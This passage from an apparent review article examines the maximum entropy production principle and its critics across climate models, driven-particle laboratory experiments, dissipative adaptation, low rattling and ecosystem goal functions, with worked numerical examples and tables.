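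### A limit, and reasons for being near it

Nycander recommended rejecting *Working at the limit* (Kleidon, 2023), but the journal published it in August 2023. In it, Kleidon no longer bases his argument on entropy production itself. He treats the atmosphere as a heat engine, which turns part of a heat flow into motion. The second law of thermodynamics limits the power of any such engine to JΔT/T_h, where J is the heat flow, ΔT the temperature difference and T_h the hotter temperature. An engineer can treat both temperatures as fixed for a steam engine running between a furnace and a river, but the heat that the atmosphere moves cools the tropics and warms the poles. A larger flow therefore reduces ΔT, so power is greatest at an intermediate flow. In the two-box example, the maximum is about 2.2 watts per square metre, at almost the same flow that maximizes entropy production.

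Kleidon argues that winds and storms, though complicated, cannot draw more power than this, and that the simple patterns visible in climate data arise because the atmosphere operates at this limit. The limit's existence follows from the energy balance and the second law, and the critics do not dispute it. But Nycander saw no support for the claim that the atmosphere operates at the limit, except the agreement with observations. Kleidon says that the maximization is specific to how atmospheric motion arises and does not generalize easily to other processes in the Earth system.

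A defence also needs a mechanism that would bring an atmosphere near its limit, and Lorenz offers one. A steady circulation has to lose energy to friction as fast as it generates it. The loss rises steeply with the flow J, roughly as αJ³, where α is small for broad, smooth circulations and large for tangled eddies. With only one kind of circulation, generation and friction can balance at almost any flow. In the two-box example, α = 0.00001 leads to a flow of about 52 watts per square metre and α = 0.001 to about 10.5, and the power is only 65 and 53 per cent of the maximum, respectively. The circulation would reach the maximum only if α happened to be 0.000066.

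Real atmospheres combine many kinds of circulation. Lorenz lets two kinds run at the same time, lists every combination of whole-number flows, and keeps those in which generation and friction nearly balance. Most of these have close to maximum power, because more combinations give a large total dissipation than a small one. If the atmosphere moves among the balanced states, it will usually be near the maximum, just as the molecules in a room are usually spread out evenly.

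This proposal makes the rotation rate relevant again, because rotation and density determine which circulations are available. A planet that spins too fast or has too little air may have no circulation smooth enough to reach the maximum. A critic can check that condition without first knowing the planet's temperatures. The counting is the weak point because it assumes that the atmosphere spends equal time in each listed state, which the equations of motion don't guarantee. Lorenz calls the ranges in a second example, with three kinds of circulation, entirely arbitrary, and he concedes that the principle does not yet have a secure footing.

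There is a little evidence that something like a tendency exists. Lorenz cites experiments with a numerical ocean model in which disturbances tended to push the circulation into steady states that produced more entropy. This no longer held when very large disturbances broke up the existing pattern of flow.

### Which entropy production?

The two-box calculation counts the entropy produced when heat moves from warm to cold, but it leaves out the much larger amount produced when ground at less than 300 kelvin absorbs sunlight with an effective temperature of about 5,700 kelvin. Including this source in the example above makes total entropy production 1,756 milliwatts per kelvin when no heat flows between the boxes, 1,767 at the half-way flow and 1,770 at the largest flow. The maximum is now at the point where the equator and pole have the same temperature, which is false of the Earth. Extending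 the system's boundary to include the absorption of sunlight therefore turns a fair prediction into a bad one. Christopher Essex raised this objection in the 1980s.

The same difficulty arises in systems without sunlight. *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (Bruers, 2007) shows it in a chain of two links, with a fixed force driving a flow through both. Only the first link's conductance is known. Maximizing the entropy production of the second link alone gives it the same conductance as the first, whereas maximizing the entropy production of the whole chain makes the second conductance infinite. Paltridge's procedure maximizes the entropy production of the second link alone, with radiation as the known link and the winds as the unknown one.

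One argument for leaving sunlight out is that the air would move the same way if electric heaters warmed the ground instead. This is a reasonable argument about causes, but it doesn't settle where to draw the boundary within the atmosphere. Pascale, Gregory and colleagues (2012), in *Vertical and horizontal processes in the global atmosphere*, estimate that heat transport towards the poles, the flow that made MEP famous, produces only 5 to 7 milliwatts per kelvin of entropy for each square metre of the Earth, compared with about 40 for upward heat transport.

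They then maximized both parts together and compared the result with FAMOUS, a global climate model. In a model with four boxes, the two directions hardly interfered with each other, and the temperatures and heat flows were fairly realistic. When they refined it to 17 bands of latitude and 11 layers of air, the large-scale pattern from equator to pole remained fairly good, but the vertical structure was unrealistic and seriously unstable. Both versions also took the absorbed sunlight and the transparency of the air from FAMOUS, so maximization had to predict only part of the climate.

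Herbert and Paillard (2013), in *Predictive use of the Maximum Entropy Production principle*, tested how much of Paltridge's success was due to adjustable coefficients. They removed these coefficients and gave their model little more than the physics of radiation and a reflectivity map from the IPSL climate model. Some results for the pre-industrial climate and the last ice age appear below.

| Model | Mean surface temperature before industry | Change at the height of the ice age |
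|---|---|---|
| MEP, fixed water vapour | 22.9 °C | −1.98 °C |
| MEP, water vapour rising with temperature | 19.9 °C | −2.9 °C |
| IPSL climate model | 15.7 °C | −2.53 °C |

They report that the heat carried from equator to pole agreed remarkably well with IPSL. The temperatures were several degrees too high, with most of the gap coming from cloudy regions and high ground such as Antarctica. Their model represented neither clouds nor elevation. With some settings, entropy production had several local maxima when water vapour could respond to temperature, so a further choice was needed to pick out a single climate.

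Tests that vary one setting in a full climate model have given conflicting results about which quantity is maximized. Long before Paltridge, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had suggested that the atmosphere generates mechanical energy about as fast as it can. In a steady state, friction dissipates this energy at the same rate, so dissipation would also be near its maximum. In the simulations of *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of circulation regimes in optically-thin, dry atmospheres* (2012), entropy production and dissipation peaked at nearly the same strength of surface friction on fast-rotating planets, but at different strengths on planets rotating at half the Earth's rate or less. Dewar (2018), in *Reconciling the Paltridge and Lorenz thermodynamic selection criteria for climate steady states*, discusses a study of two other settings, the rate at which cloud droplets turn to rain and the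 rate at which rising air mixes with its surroundings. Realistic values of these settings fitted maximum dissipation of motion but did not maximize the entropy production of the material climate. Dewar proposes a more general entropy production that includes both kinds of dissipation, so that each older principle would be an approximation of the new one. This may be right, but he chose the broader quantity after the narrower one had failed, so it still needs to succeed in a new test.

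Predictions of climate change have been less successful. One early use of Paltridge's procedure gave almost no extra warming at the poles for a doubling of carbon dioxide, because the model had no melting ice to darken the surface. A later attempt gave an implausible loss of cloud. Paltridge wrote in the abstract of *A Story and a Recommendation about the Principle of Maximum Entropy Production* (2009) that the principle "has yet to become remarkable for its practical applications".

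### Dewar's derivations

The principle would be better supported if it followed from established physics. Two papers by Roderick Dewar, published in 2003 and 2005, seemed to derive it and encouraged many of the later applications. Dewar started from maximum entropy inference, a method developed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Suppose you know only that a die's rolls average 4.5, rather than a fair die's 3.5. Many sets of probabilities fit that fact. Jaynes's method selects the one with the greatest information entropy, −Σ p ln p, because choosing it assumes the least beyond what you know. In this set, the probability of a six is about 35 per cent and that of a one is about 5 per cent.

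Dewar applied this method to the microscopic paths a driven system might follow over time. He chose the path probabilities that maximize information entropy, given the initial state and the average flows on the boundary. If states that produce more entropy can arise by more paths, they are more probable, and MEP follows.

Bruers checked the reasoning in a small model in which flows between sites randomly change direction. He found three derivations in the two papers and a problem with each. The first assumes that the number of paths grows with entropy production. In his model, close to equilibrium, the number shrinks as entropy production grows, so the same argument leads to *minimum* entropy production. The second approximates the spread of possible flows by a bell curve around the average flow F, then uses it to compare F with the reverse flow −F. A bell curve that is accurate near F is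 reliable at −F only if the two are close together, so F must be small and the system near equilibrium. An atmosphere with strong winds is not near equilibrium in this sense. G. Grinstein and R. Linsker published a similar criticism of the second derivation in the same year, and Singh and O'Neill report that Dewar conceded it in 2009.

Dewar's third derivation, in an appendix, concerns the entropy production of the entire system. This corresponds to maximizing over the whole chain in Bruers's example, but Paltridge maximized over one link, so even a flawless proof would not have explained why Paltridge's model worked.

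Paquette (2017) made a more basic criticism in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*. Dewar's starting formula gives equal probability to any two histories that begin in the same state and have the same average flows. For example, a speck of dust jostled by molecules in a liquid might start and end at rest and barely move in between, or it might shoot off and come to rest again. The average flow of energy into the speck is zero in both histories, so the formula treats them as equally probable, even though the second needs a far less likely series of collisions.

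### Law or method of inference

After these criticisms, Dewar changed his claim for the principle. In 2009 he described MEP as an inference procedure, which turns physical assumptions into predictions. If you use Jaynes's method to predict that the die will land on six 35 per cent of the time, and it does so half the time, your assumptions left out a fact about the die, but the method hasn't failed. In the same way, a wrong prediction from MEP would show that the modeller had left out a constraint.

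The procedure by itself can't be refuted, because its users can always blame the assumptions, and some supporters have said that it can't be falsified. Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, object to this reading. They regard MEP as a physical principle and propose a clear test. At a point where a complex system can switch between several steady states, an experimenter would measure the entropy production of each. If the system most probably goes to the state with the least, the principle is false. But they also list five restrictions, and exclude systems whose total entropy production is just the sum of independent parts. They use these exclusions to set aside the published counterexamples, so a fair test would have to establish beforehand that the system qualifies. They suggest that Paltridge's model may have worked because its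 flows are nearly proportional to the forces behind them, but say that they have no final answer.

The inference reading can still yield risky predictions if its users write down the constraints first. For the Earth, the predicted value is 30 kelvin and the actual value is 20, which suggests a missing constraint. Rotation is an obvious candidate, but when Jupp and Cox added it to their model, the Earth's predicted state stayed at the half-way point, so rotation does not explain the gap in that model. Somebody who wants to keep the principle has to name another constraint and show that it corrects the prediction for the Earth without making the one for Titan wrong. This is a real test, but it tests a particular list of constraints combined with maximization.

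Goody saw that if modellers keep repairing the procedure by adding constraints, eventually only one possible state is left and there is nothing to maximize. The upward flow of heat comes close to this. Once a modeller includes the overturning of air past a threshold, the temperature drop follows from that threshold and the balance of radiation, and maximizing entropy production adds nothing. The procedure is most useful when a modeller knows enough constraints to narrow the answer down but not enough to fix it. Its predictions then need to be better than a random choice among the remaining states.

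Singh and O'Neill conclude that the validity and usefulness of MEP "remain aspirational". Climate scientists have only a few planets to compare and can't change the rotation of any of them, whereas experimenters can alter the forces on a small driven system and observe the state it settles into.

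## Driven particles that organize themselves: entropy production in the laboratory and dissipative adaptation

In the laboratory, an experimenter can sometimes calculate a system's greatest possible entropy production before the system starts to change. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, did this for silver particles suspended in alcohol.

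Experimenters filled glass vials with about 10 millilitres of isopropanol containing silver flakes or nanowires, placed two steel needles 6 millimetres apart in each vial, and applied a voltage between the needles. A resistor in series with the vial limited the current. The electric field gives every particle a positive and a negative end, so the particles attract one another end to end and form chains. Once a chain connects the needles, current flows through it and releases heat. Heat released at a rate P into surroundings at temperature T produces entropy at the rate P/T, so measuring the current and the voltage is enough to determine entropy production.

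In a typical run with flakes, the vial's resistance stayed very high for about five minutes and then dropped about a hundredfold. In a fast recording, another such drop took half a millisecond. Higher voltages shortened the wait before the drop. For nanowires, doubling the voltage made the wait about a hundred times shorter, although waits at the same voltage also varied by up to about a hundredfold. Some vials never formed a chain because the silver sank to the bottom first. In 21 listed runs with flakes, all of which formed a chain, the final current averaged 96.6 per cent of the maximum that the circuit allowed.

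The main experiment used two vials of flakes connected in parallel, so that both always had the same voltage across them. In one run at 80 volts, the current through one vial jumped after about 20 seconds, while the current through the other fell almost to zero and stayed there. In 14 of the 15 listed runs, only one vial formed a lasting chain. The exception was at 300 volts, where the two vials carried 54 and 44 per cent of the maximum current. In another run, the chain in one vial broke after about 140 seconds and the current shifted to the other vial.

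The first vial to form a chain prevents the other from forming one by lowering the voltage across both. When the chain carries 98 per cent of the maximum current in an 80-volt run, the series resistor takes nearly all of the voltage, leaving only about 2 volts across each vial. Flakes need at least 40 volts to assemble.

Han and colleagues take these results as support for Rod Swenson's proposed law that a system follows whichever available path produces entropy fastest at each moment. The MEP of climate science instead concerns the steady state that a system ends up in. Han and colleagues suggest that natural selection is a special case of the process Swenson's law describes. They also extrapolate human energy use to about 2600, when it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

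### Heat in the vial and heat in the circuit

Let V be the voltage of the supply, R the resistance of the series resistor and r the resistance of the sample. The current is I = V/(R + r), and

heat in the sample = rI² = rV²/(R + r)²

total heat = VI = V²/(R + r)

The slope of the first expression with respect to r is V²(R − r)/(R + r)³, so heat in the sample is greatest when r = R, while total heat is greatest when r = 0. The circuit therefore behaves like Bruers's chain of two links. The table gives the values for a 100-volt supply and a 100-kilohm resistor.

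| Sample resistance (kΩ) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (mA) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Heat in the sample (mW) | 1.0 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total heat (mW) | 1.0 | 9.1 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 100 |

As a chain conducts better, the heat produced in its own vial first rises and then falls, while the heat produced in the whole circuit keeps rising. Whether the particles maximize entropy production therefore depends on where the system boundary is drawn, as it did with sunlight in the climate models.

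The experiments include runs that fit each boundary. In a run with nanowires at 18 volts, the sample's resistance fell from about a thousand times the resistor's to about the same value, and the vial's heat stayed close to its maximum until the measurement ended, but total heat was then only about half of its maximum. With a typical chain of flakes, current and total heat were both at 96.6 per cent of their maximums, but the formula puts the vial's own heat at only about 13 per cent of its maximum. Someone who chose the boundary after each run could report that heat was nearly maximized both times.

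Han and colleagues count the heat from the whole circuit, and earlier experiments with carbon nanotubes support that choice. The nanotubes also formed conducting chains, which broke in avalanches when they overheated. The avalanches stopped once the supply circuit released more heat than the chains did, and the network kept becoming more conductive. So these systems don't maximize the heat in the sample, because they can keep changing after it peaks. The results are consistent with maximizing the total heat, but also with the simpler description that the resistance keeps falling.

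A score of 97 per cent for total heat is also less impressive than it looks. Any connection with less than a tenth of the resistor's resistance scores over 90 per cent, and a copper wire between the needles would score almost 100. Most of the runs with flakes used a 500-kilohm resistor, so even a 50-kilohm chain would have scored about 91 per cent. Han and colleagues avoid circular reasoning about constraints by calculating the maximum from the circuit diagram beforehand. But almost any good conductor gets close to this maximum, so the test has little power.

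The competition between vials doesn't support the claim about total heat either. If one chain has a resistance of 3.5 kilohms in the example circuit, total heat is 96.6 milliwatts, and a second such chain in parallel would raise it to 98.3. The first chain shuts out the second and so keeps the circuit slightly further from its maximum. Han and colleagues accept that a principle about final states would favour two chains, and they regard the exclusion as evidence for Swenson's law about paths. But testing that law would require knowing which vial is on the faster path before either has won. The two vials are nominally identical, and Han and colleagues attribute the outcome to small random differences between them. Correctly predicting the winner from the currents before the jump would be real evidence for the law.

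### Fixed voltage and fixed current

With a fixed voltage V across it, a sample of resistance r releases heat at the rate V²/r. With a fixed current I through it, the rate is I²r. Suppose the particles rearrange themselves so that the resistance falls from 100 to 50 kilohms. If the supply holds 10 volts across the sample, the heat rises from 1 milliwatt to 2. If it holds the current at 0.1 milliamps instead, the heat falls from 1 milliwatt to 0.5. So the same rearrangement raises entropy production at fixed voltage and lowers it at fixed current.

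This also explains the peak in the table. While the sample's resistance is much larger than the resistor's, nearly all the voltage is across the sample, so it is close to the fixed-voltage case. Once the sample's resistance is much smaller, the resistor sets the current, and the sample is close to the fixed-current case.

A supply that holds the current fixed could therefore separate two explanations that make the same prediction at fixed voltage. It has to apply a high voltage at first to push the current through the disordered particles, so chains should still form. If they do, the vial and the resistor will together produce less heat as the chains form. This would show that the particles tend towards low resistance, and that higher entropy production is a side effect of the way experimenters usually power them.

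The same question applies to an earlier experiment. In *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) applied a high voltage to metal beads in a viscous liquid. The beads formed a branching tree that crept about like a worm, moved to places where it received more energy, and repaired itself when it broke. Kondepudi and colleagues called this evolution "end-directed" because it led toward a higher rate of entropy production. Self-repair is good evidence of a tendency, but the tree has no goal, just as the metal blocks that settle at a common temperature have none. Electrical forces and the flow of the liquid move the beads, and a lower resistance meant more dissipation because a voltage drove the system.

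### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England has looked for a more general reason why matter organizes itself when an outside source keeps supplying energy. His hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, is that such matter drifts towards arrangements that it reaches by absorbing a lot of work from the source and releasing it as heat. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) stress in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* that their argument for it does not rely on reproduction or natural selection.

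They start from a relation established by Gavin Crooks. Consider a particular path that a system might follow while it exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T. If the system releases heat Q along the way, then

probability of the path / probability of the reversed path = exp(Q/kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is roughly the energy of one random molecular kick. In the reversed path, both the motion and the external drive run backwards. A path that releases 5 kT of heat is exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as its reverse. Once energy has spread into the surroundings, it is very unlikely to return in the right way to undo the change.

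The relation compares a path only with its own reverse, so it does not show that driven systems favour the paths that release the most heat. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, credits an anonymous referee with pointing out that a path can be much more likely than its reverse without being more likely than a completely different path from the same starting point. Brown and Sivak (2019), in their review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines*, nevertheless conclude that driven systems favour the paths that release the most heat when they summarize England's work.

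For example, suppose a molecule in state A can change to state B, releasing 5 kT of heat, or to state C, releasing 1 kT. Over some period, the probability of the reverse change is 1 in 100,000 from B and 1 in 100 from C.

| Change | Heat released | Probability of reverse | Probability of forward change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 kT | 0.00001 | 0.0015 |
| A to C | 1 kT | 0.01 | 0.027 |

Both changes obey the relation exactly, but the molecule is 18 times more likely to go to C than to B, even though going to C releases a fifth as much heat. A high energy barrier between A and B could cause this, because it would make that change rare both ways without altering the ratio of 148 between the two directions.

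Perunov and colleagues don't overlook this. Their formula for the relative chance of reaching B or C from the same start is approximately

ln[P(B)/P(C)] = Δ ln Ω + ln(ratio of return probabilities) + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for B minus the value for C. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. The return probabilities show how easily the system can reach the outcome and return. Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies between paths.

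The correction Φ can outweigh the average Ψ. If the heat follows a bell curve, Φ is half its variance. Suppose one outcome releases 10 kT on average with a standard deviation of 4 kT, so that Ψ − Φ = 10 − 8 = 2. Another releases 5 kT on average with a standard deviation of 1 kT, so that Ψ − Φ = 4.5. With the other terms equal, the second outcome is about 12 times likelier, although it releases half as much heat on average. Perunov and colleagues say their theory does not predict a maximum of average dissipation. They expect a preference for reliable dissipation among outcomes that are equally disordered and equally easy to reach. They argue that many outcomes will meet those conditions in a large collection of particles because it has so many possible arrangements.

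"Equally easy to reach" is a demanding condition, as their own example shows. A particle sits in the middle of three places in a row, with a barrier of height ΔE on each side. An external drive rapidly raises and lowers both the left-hand place and its barrier, so that returning from the left is always as hard as returning from the right. If ΔE is 10 kT, then at the most favourable moment of each cycle the particle is 148 times as likely to hop left as right, and a hop to the left releases 5 kT more heat. Averaged over the cycle, it hops left about 27 times as often. So when returning is equally hard on both sides, the drive favours the path that releases more heat.

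If the barrier on the right is lowered by 6 kT and nothing else changes, hops to the right become about 400 times as frequent, although they still release no heat. The particle's first move is now about 15 times as likely to be to the right. It also returns from the right more easily, so in the long run it would still spend more time on the left. Before then, its position depends on the barriers as well as the heat.

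Baiesi and Maes (2018), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, generalize this criticism. Dissipation measures how much likelier a process is than its reverse, but a system's behaviour also depends on quantities that are the same in both directions, such as how easily it changes state. They give examples of molecular motors, biological clocks and sensory adaptation to a steady stimulus that work worse with more dissipation in some conditions. Brown and Sivak also end their review with a warning against "overzealous usage of optimization arguments", because evolved machines may come close to their best performance without reaching it.

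### Seeking energy and avoiding it

The formula doesn't determine what driven systems will do, so researchers have studied them with simulations and simple models. Kachman, Owen and England simulated a toy chemistry in which particles form and break bonds while a periodic force shakes them. In some cases the bonds rearranged until the structure, which then absorbed more work, resonated with the force as a swing does when someone pushes it in rhythm. Marsh describes another case, in which absorbing a lot of work drove the system through changes it couldn't easily undo, into arrangements that absorbed less work than the earlier ones.

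Horowitz and England simulated networks of randomly chosen reactions among many chemical species, in which strong driving was available only at rare combinations of concentrations. Over time, the networks tended towards finely tuned states in which the driving took extreme values. These simulations show that driven matter can adjust itself to its energy source, but they don't show that it always does so by absorbing more energy.

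Some very small systems can either nearly stop absorbing energy or keep absorbing it. Werlang, Matos and colleagues (2022), in *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems*, analysed quantum systems with only a few energy levels. In one of them, light lifts the system from a low level, *a*, to a high level, from which it can fall back to *a* or down to another low level, *b*. The light has no effect on a system in *b*, so after a number of cycles the system is almost certainly in *b*, and at low temperatures it absorbs hardly any more energy. In a system with one low level and two high ones, light that drives one of the upward jumps keeps the system absorbing and releasing energy indefinitely. A system with four levels behaves in either way, depending on which jump the light drives.

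Words such as "seeking" and "avoiding" describe the outcome here. The system that "avoids" energy is in *b* because it can get into *b* but can hardly get out.

The same kind of trap is the cleanest example of dissipative adaptation. Valente, Brito and Werlang (2021), in *Quantum dissipative adaptation*, exactly solved a model with two low levels and one high level, for a single photon arriving at zero temperature. The probability of ending in *b* is proportional to the average work that the system absorbs from the photon, and the reverse change has zero probability, so the hypothesis holds for this model. But once the system has settled in *b*, it no longer absorbs or dissipates anything. Dissipative adaptation concerns the work absorbed on the way to a state, whereas MEP concerns the rate at which the final state produces entropy, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

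### Low rattling

Sand on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate stays still, because grains that land anywhere else get thrown off again. In a liquid that is warmer in some places than in others, small particles can gather in the cold regions for a similar reason, since weaker molecular kicks take longer to move them on. Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021), in *Low rattling*, proposed that many driven systems organize themselves in this way. (In a later review, England, who worked on both ideas, discusses low rattling together with dissipative adaptation.)

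*Rattling* measures how much an arrangement's motion varies at random under the drive. To estimate it, an experimenter starts the system in an arrangement q several times, lets it run briefly, and records how far each part moves, divided by the square root of the time elapsed. The covariance matrix C(q) summarizes how widely these movements scatter and how they vary together. Then

R(q) = ½ log det C(q)

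and the predicted share of time that the system spends in q is

p(q) ∝ exp(−γR(q))

where γ is a constant of order 1 that depends on the system. If γ is 1, an arrangement whose movements scatter twice as widely in one direction, and are otherwise the same, should be half as common. The prediction has content because the short runs measure only what happens near q, whereas p(q) depends on where the system goes over a long time.

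Chvykov and colleagues tested it with small robots, each made of three links joined by two motorized hinges. A robot can't move by itself because its arms don't touch the ground, but several robots inside a ring push one another about. When three robots repeated the same pattern of arm movements, over 99 per cent of the probability fell on 0.1 per cent of the possible arrangements. In these arrangements the robots moved in regular "dances", and rattling was exceptionally low. The formula also held approximately in a simulation of 15 robots.

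They then changed the drive. A different pattern of arm movements produced different dances, with little overlap. When the robots switched at random between patterns A and B, an arrangement had to have low rattling under both to survive, and the theory gives

1/p_AB ∝ 1/p_A + 1/p_B

An arrangement with a share of 10 per cent under each pattern should then be about 50 times as common as one with 10 per cent under A and 0.1 per cent under B. The measured shares agreed with the formula. Adding random arm movements broke up the dances, as heating melts a crystal, but the relation between rattling and probability still held.

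This is much stronger evidence than the current in the silver chains, because the experimenters measured the proposed quantity separately from the result, changed it by reprogramming the arms, and predicted where the system would go. The robots' programs contain nothing about rattling, so the dances show that a system can have a tendency without having a goal.

Low rattling doesn't imply either low or high entropy production. Chvykov and colleagues note that large but regular oscillations don't help a system wander into other arrangements. A dance can therefore use a lot of energy and still rattle very little.

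### When the prediction fails

Chvykov and colleagues expected their principle to hold when a system's motion is too "messy" for any overall symmetry or constraint to simplify it. According to Georgia Tech's *Rattling Physics with New Math*, this left the principle "too vague to be more broadly tested". In *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states*, Calvert and Randall (2023) made the principle precise for systems that jump at random between a finite number of states.

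In such a system, the share of time spent in a state is proportional to how often the system visits it multiplied by how long each visit lasts:

π(x) ∝ v(x)/q(x)

Here π(x) is the share of time the system spends in state x, v(x) is the share of visits that are to x, and q(x) is the rate at which the system leaves x. The logarithm of q corresponds to rattling, and an observer can measure it without looking at any other state, but the share of visits depends on the whole network of jumps. If visits to one state last 50 times as long as visits to another but happen one-hundredth as often, the system spends half as much time in the first state, even though its rattling is lower.

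Let s be the correlation between log v and −log q over all the states, and let w be the standard deviation of log v divided by that of log q. Calvert and Randall proved that the correlation between log π and −log q is

ρ = (1 + sw)/√(1 + 2sw + w²)

If visits vary less than exit rates on this logarithmic scale, w is below 1 and ρ is always positive, so states that the system leaves slowly tend to be common. If the two vary equally and independently, w = 1 and s = 0, which gives ρ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. This is close to the value Calvert and Randall found in networks with one common type of random jump rate. The correlation ρ is negative only if s is below −1/w, which requires a strong enough tendency for frequently visited states to have short stays.

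This does happen in some simple models. In one, ants choose between two paths to food and recruit one another, and ρ drops from about 1 to about −1 as the colony grows past roughly 50 ants. A two-particle model in *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses* (Calvert and Randall, 2025) shows why. The particles hop clockwise around a ring of L + 2 sites. A particle with y empty sites in front of it hops at rate α^y, or not at all if y is zero.

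When α is greater than 1, particles with more room move faster. A particle that has fallen behind catches up, so the two are usually about evenly spaced. They also leave this arrangement most slowly, so low rattling correctly predicts it. On a large ring ρ is about 0.97. When α is less than 1, particles with more room move more slowly, so the two bunch together and ρ is about −0.97. For most arrangements, the more common an arrangement is, the faster the particles now leave it.

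Whether even this counts as a failure depends on how one scores the prediction. If α is 0.9 and L is 100, the formulas for this model imply that the particles spend more than 99.9 per cent of their time with one directly behind the other. The particle behind can't move and the one in front hardly ever does, so these two arrangements are the slowest to leave. Low rattling therefore correctly predicts where the particles usually are. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it weights all 101 arrangements equally, so the other 99 outweigh these two.

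No quantity measured at a single state can predict how common that state is in every driven system. Calvert and Randall cite Rolf Landauer's argument from the 1970s that changing the jumps between some states can alter the relative probability of other states not directly involved in those jumps. Suppose that two states have the same exit rate and release heat at the same rate while the system occupies them. If a change elsewhere makes the system enter one of them more often, that state becomes more common, although nothing about the state itself has changed. The objection therefore applies to ranking states by their own entropy production as well as by low rattling.

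None of these experiments establishes a general tendency to maximize entropy production, though driven particles do have real tendencies. Silver particles form arrangements with lower resistance if the voltage is high enough to assemble them before they sink, and this releases more heat in the circuit when the supply's voltage is fixed. Dissipative adaptation favours outcomes that release heat reliably, but only among those that are about equally disordered and accessible. Systems with irregular motion are usually found in the arrangements that the drive disturbs least, unless they reach those arrangements too rarely for the long stays to compensate.

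## Ecosystems: maximum power, exergy and other goal functions

An abandoned field usually fills with weeds, then shrubs, and in many climates eventually becomes a forest. During this process, called succession, the community captures more energy, stores more living matter and uses more energy to maintain itself. Since the 1920s ecologists have proposed various quantities, called *goal functions*, that a developing ecosystem might increase. Fath (2017), in *Systems Ecology, Energy Networks, and a Path to Sustainability*, distinguishes a weak sense, in which the quantity only tracks the ecosystem's development, from a strong sense, in which the quantity drives that development. The weak sense claims at most a tendency, so ecologists also need a mechanism to justify the strong one.

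### What ecosystems are supposed to increase

In 1922 Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection tends to increase the total mass of living matter, the rate at which matter circulates through it, and "the total energy flux through the system" (quoted in *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*). His reason was that organisms compete, and those that capture and use energy faster and more effectively than others have a selective advantage (Hall and McWhirter 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*).

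Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton proposed in 1955 that systems maximize *useful* power, and that this requires an intermediate efficiency. For example, suppose that a heavy weight sinks through oil and hauls up a lighter one over a pulley. Let X be the pull of the heavy weight and Y that of the light one, and suppose that they move at a speed k(X − Y). The efficiency is e = Y/X, the share of the energy that goes into lifting. Then

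useful power = kX²e(1 − e)

waste heat per second = kX²(1 − e)²

| Efficiency | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful power (in units of kX²) | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Waste heat | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total energy used | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A weight with no load to lift sinks quickly but does no useful work, while a weight lifting an equal load is perfectly efficient but doesn't move. If speed is proportional to the difference in pull, useful power is greatest at an efficiency of one half. With a different relationship, the peak would lie elsewhere.

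This machine produces the most waste heat when it has no load, so maximum useful power and maximum entropy production (MEP) are different states. Salthe, in *Maximum Power And Maximum Entropy Production*, likewise expects MEP to favour faster work than maximum power does. Yet Chapman, Childers and Vallino (2016), in *How the Second Law of Thermodynamics Has Informed Ecosystem Ecology*, conclude that ecosystems maximize power and entropy production together. The disagreement is at least partly about the word "power", which many ecologists, including Fath, use for the total flow of energy. If an ecosystem's biomass is constant and no organic matter leaves it, all the energy its organisms capture eventually leaves as heat, so total flow and heat production rise together.

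Two other proposals concern what an ecosystem stores and how it is organized. *Exergy* is the work that a system could do while coming to equilibrium with its surroundings. Sven Jørgensen's version for ecosystems, eco-exergy, is

Σ βᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is the concentration of species i's biomass and βᵢ is a weight that is larger for species with more genetic information. Robert Ulanowicz proposed *ascendency*, which combines the amount of energy flowing through a food web with how narrowly the web channels it:

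A = Σ Tᵢⱼ log₂[Tᵢⱼ T/(OᵢIⱼ)]

Here Tᵢⱼ is the flow from i to j, Oᵢ is the total flow out of i, Iⱼ is the total flow into j, and T is the sum of all the flows. If energy leaving each source went to destinations at random, in proportion to their total inflow, the flow from i to j would be OᵢIⱼ/T. The logarithm therefore measures how far the actual flow exceeds the random one.

### One food web in two states

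An invented food web has three compartments: plants, grazers and omnivores. In state A the omnivores eat only grazers. In state B they eat plants too, and the plants capture slightly more sunlight. Both states are steady.

| Flow of energy (units per day) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight to plants | 100 | 110 |
| Plants to grazers | 50 | 30 |
| Plants to omnivores | 0 | 30 |
| Grazers to omnivores | 20 | 10 |
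| Heat from plants | 50 | 50 |
| Heat from grazers | 30 | 20 |
| Heat from omnivores | 20 | 40 |
| Sum of all flows, T | 270 | 290 |
| Ascendency, A | 335 | 323 |

In state A, 100 units leave the plants and 50 enter the grazers, so random mixing would send 100 × 50/270 = 18.5 units from plants to grazers. The actual flow of 50 is 2.7 times as large. Since log₂ 2.7 is 1.43, this flow contributes 50 × 1.43 = 71.6 to the ascendency. The same calculation for the other flows brings the total to 335.

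State B captures more energy and releases more heat, so it ranks higher on Lotka's energy flux and on the ecosystem's entropy production. State A ranks higher on ascendency because its energy follows narrower routes. An ecosystem that moved from A to B would therefore support one goal function and contradict another.

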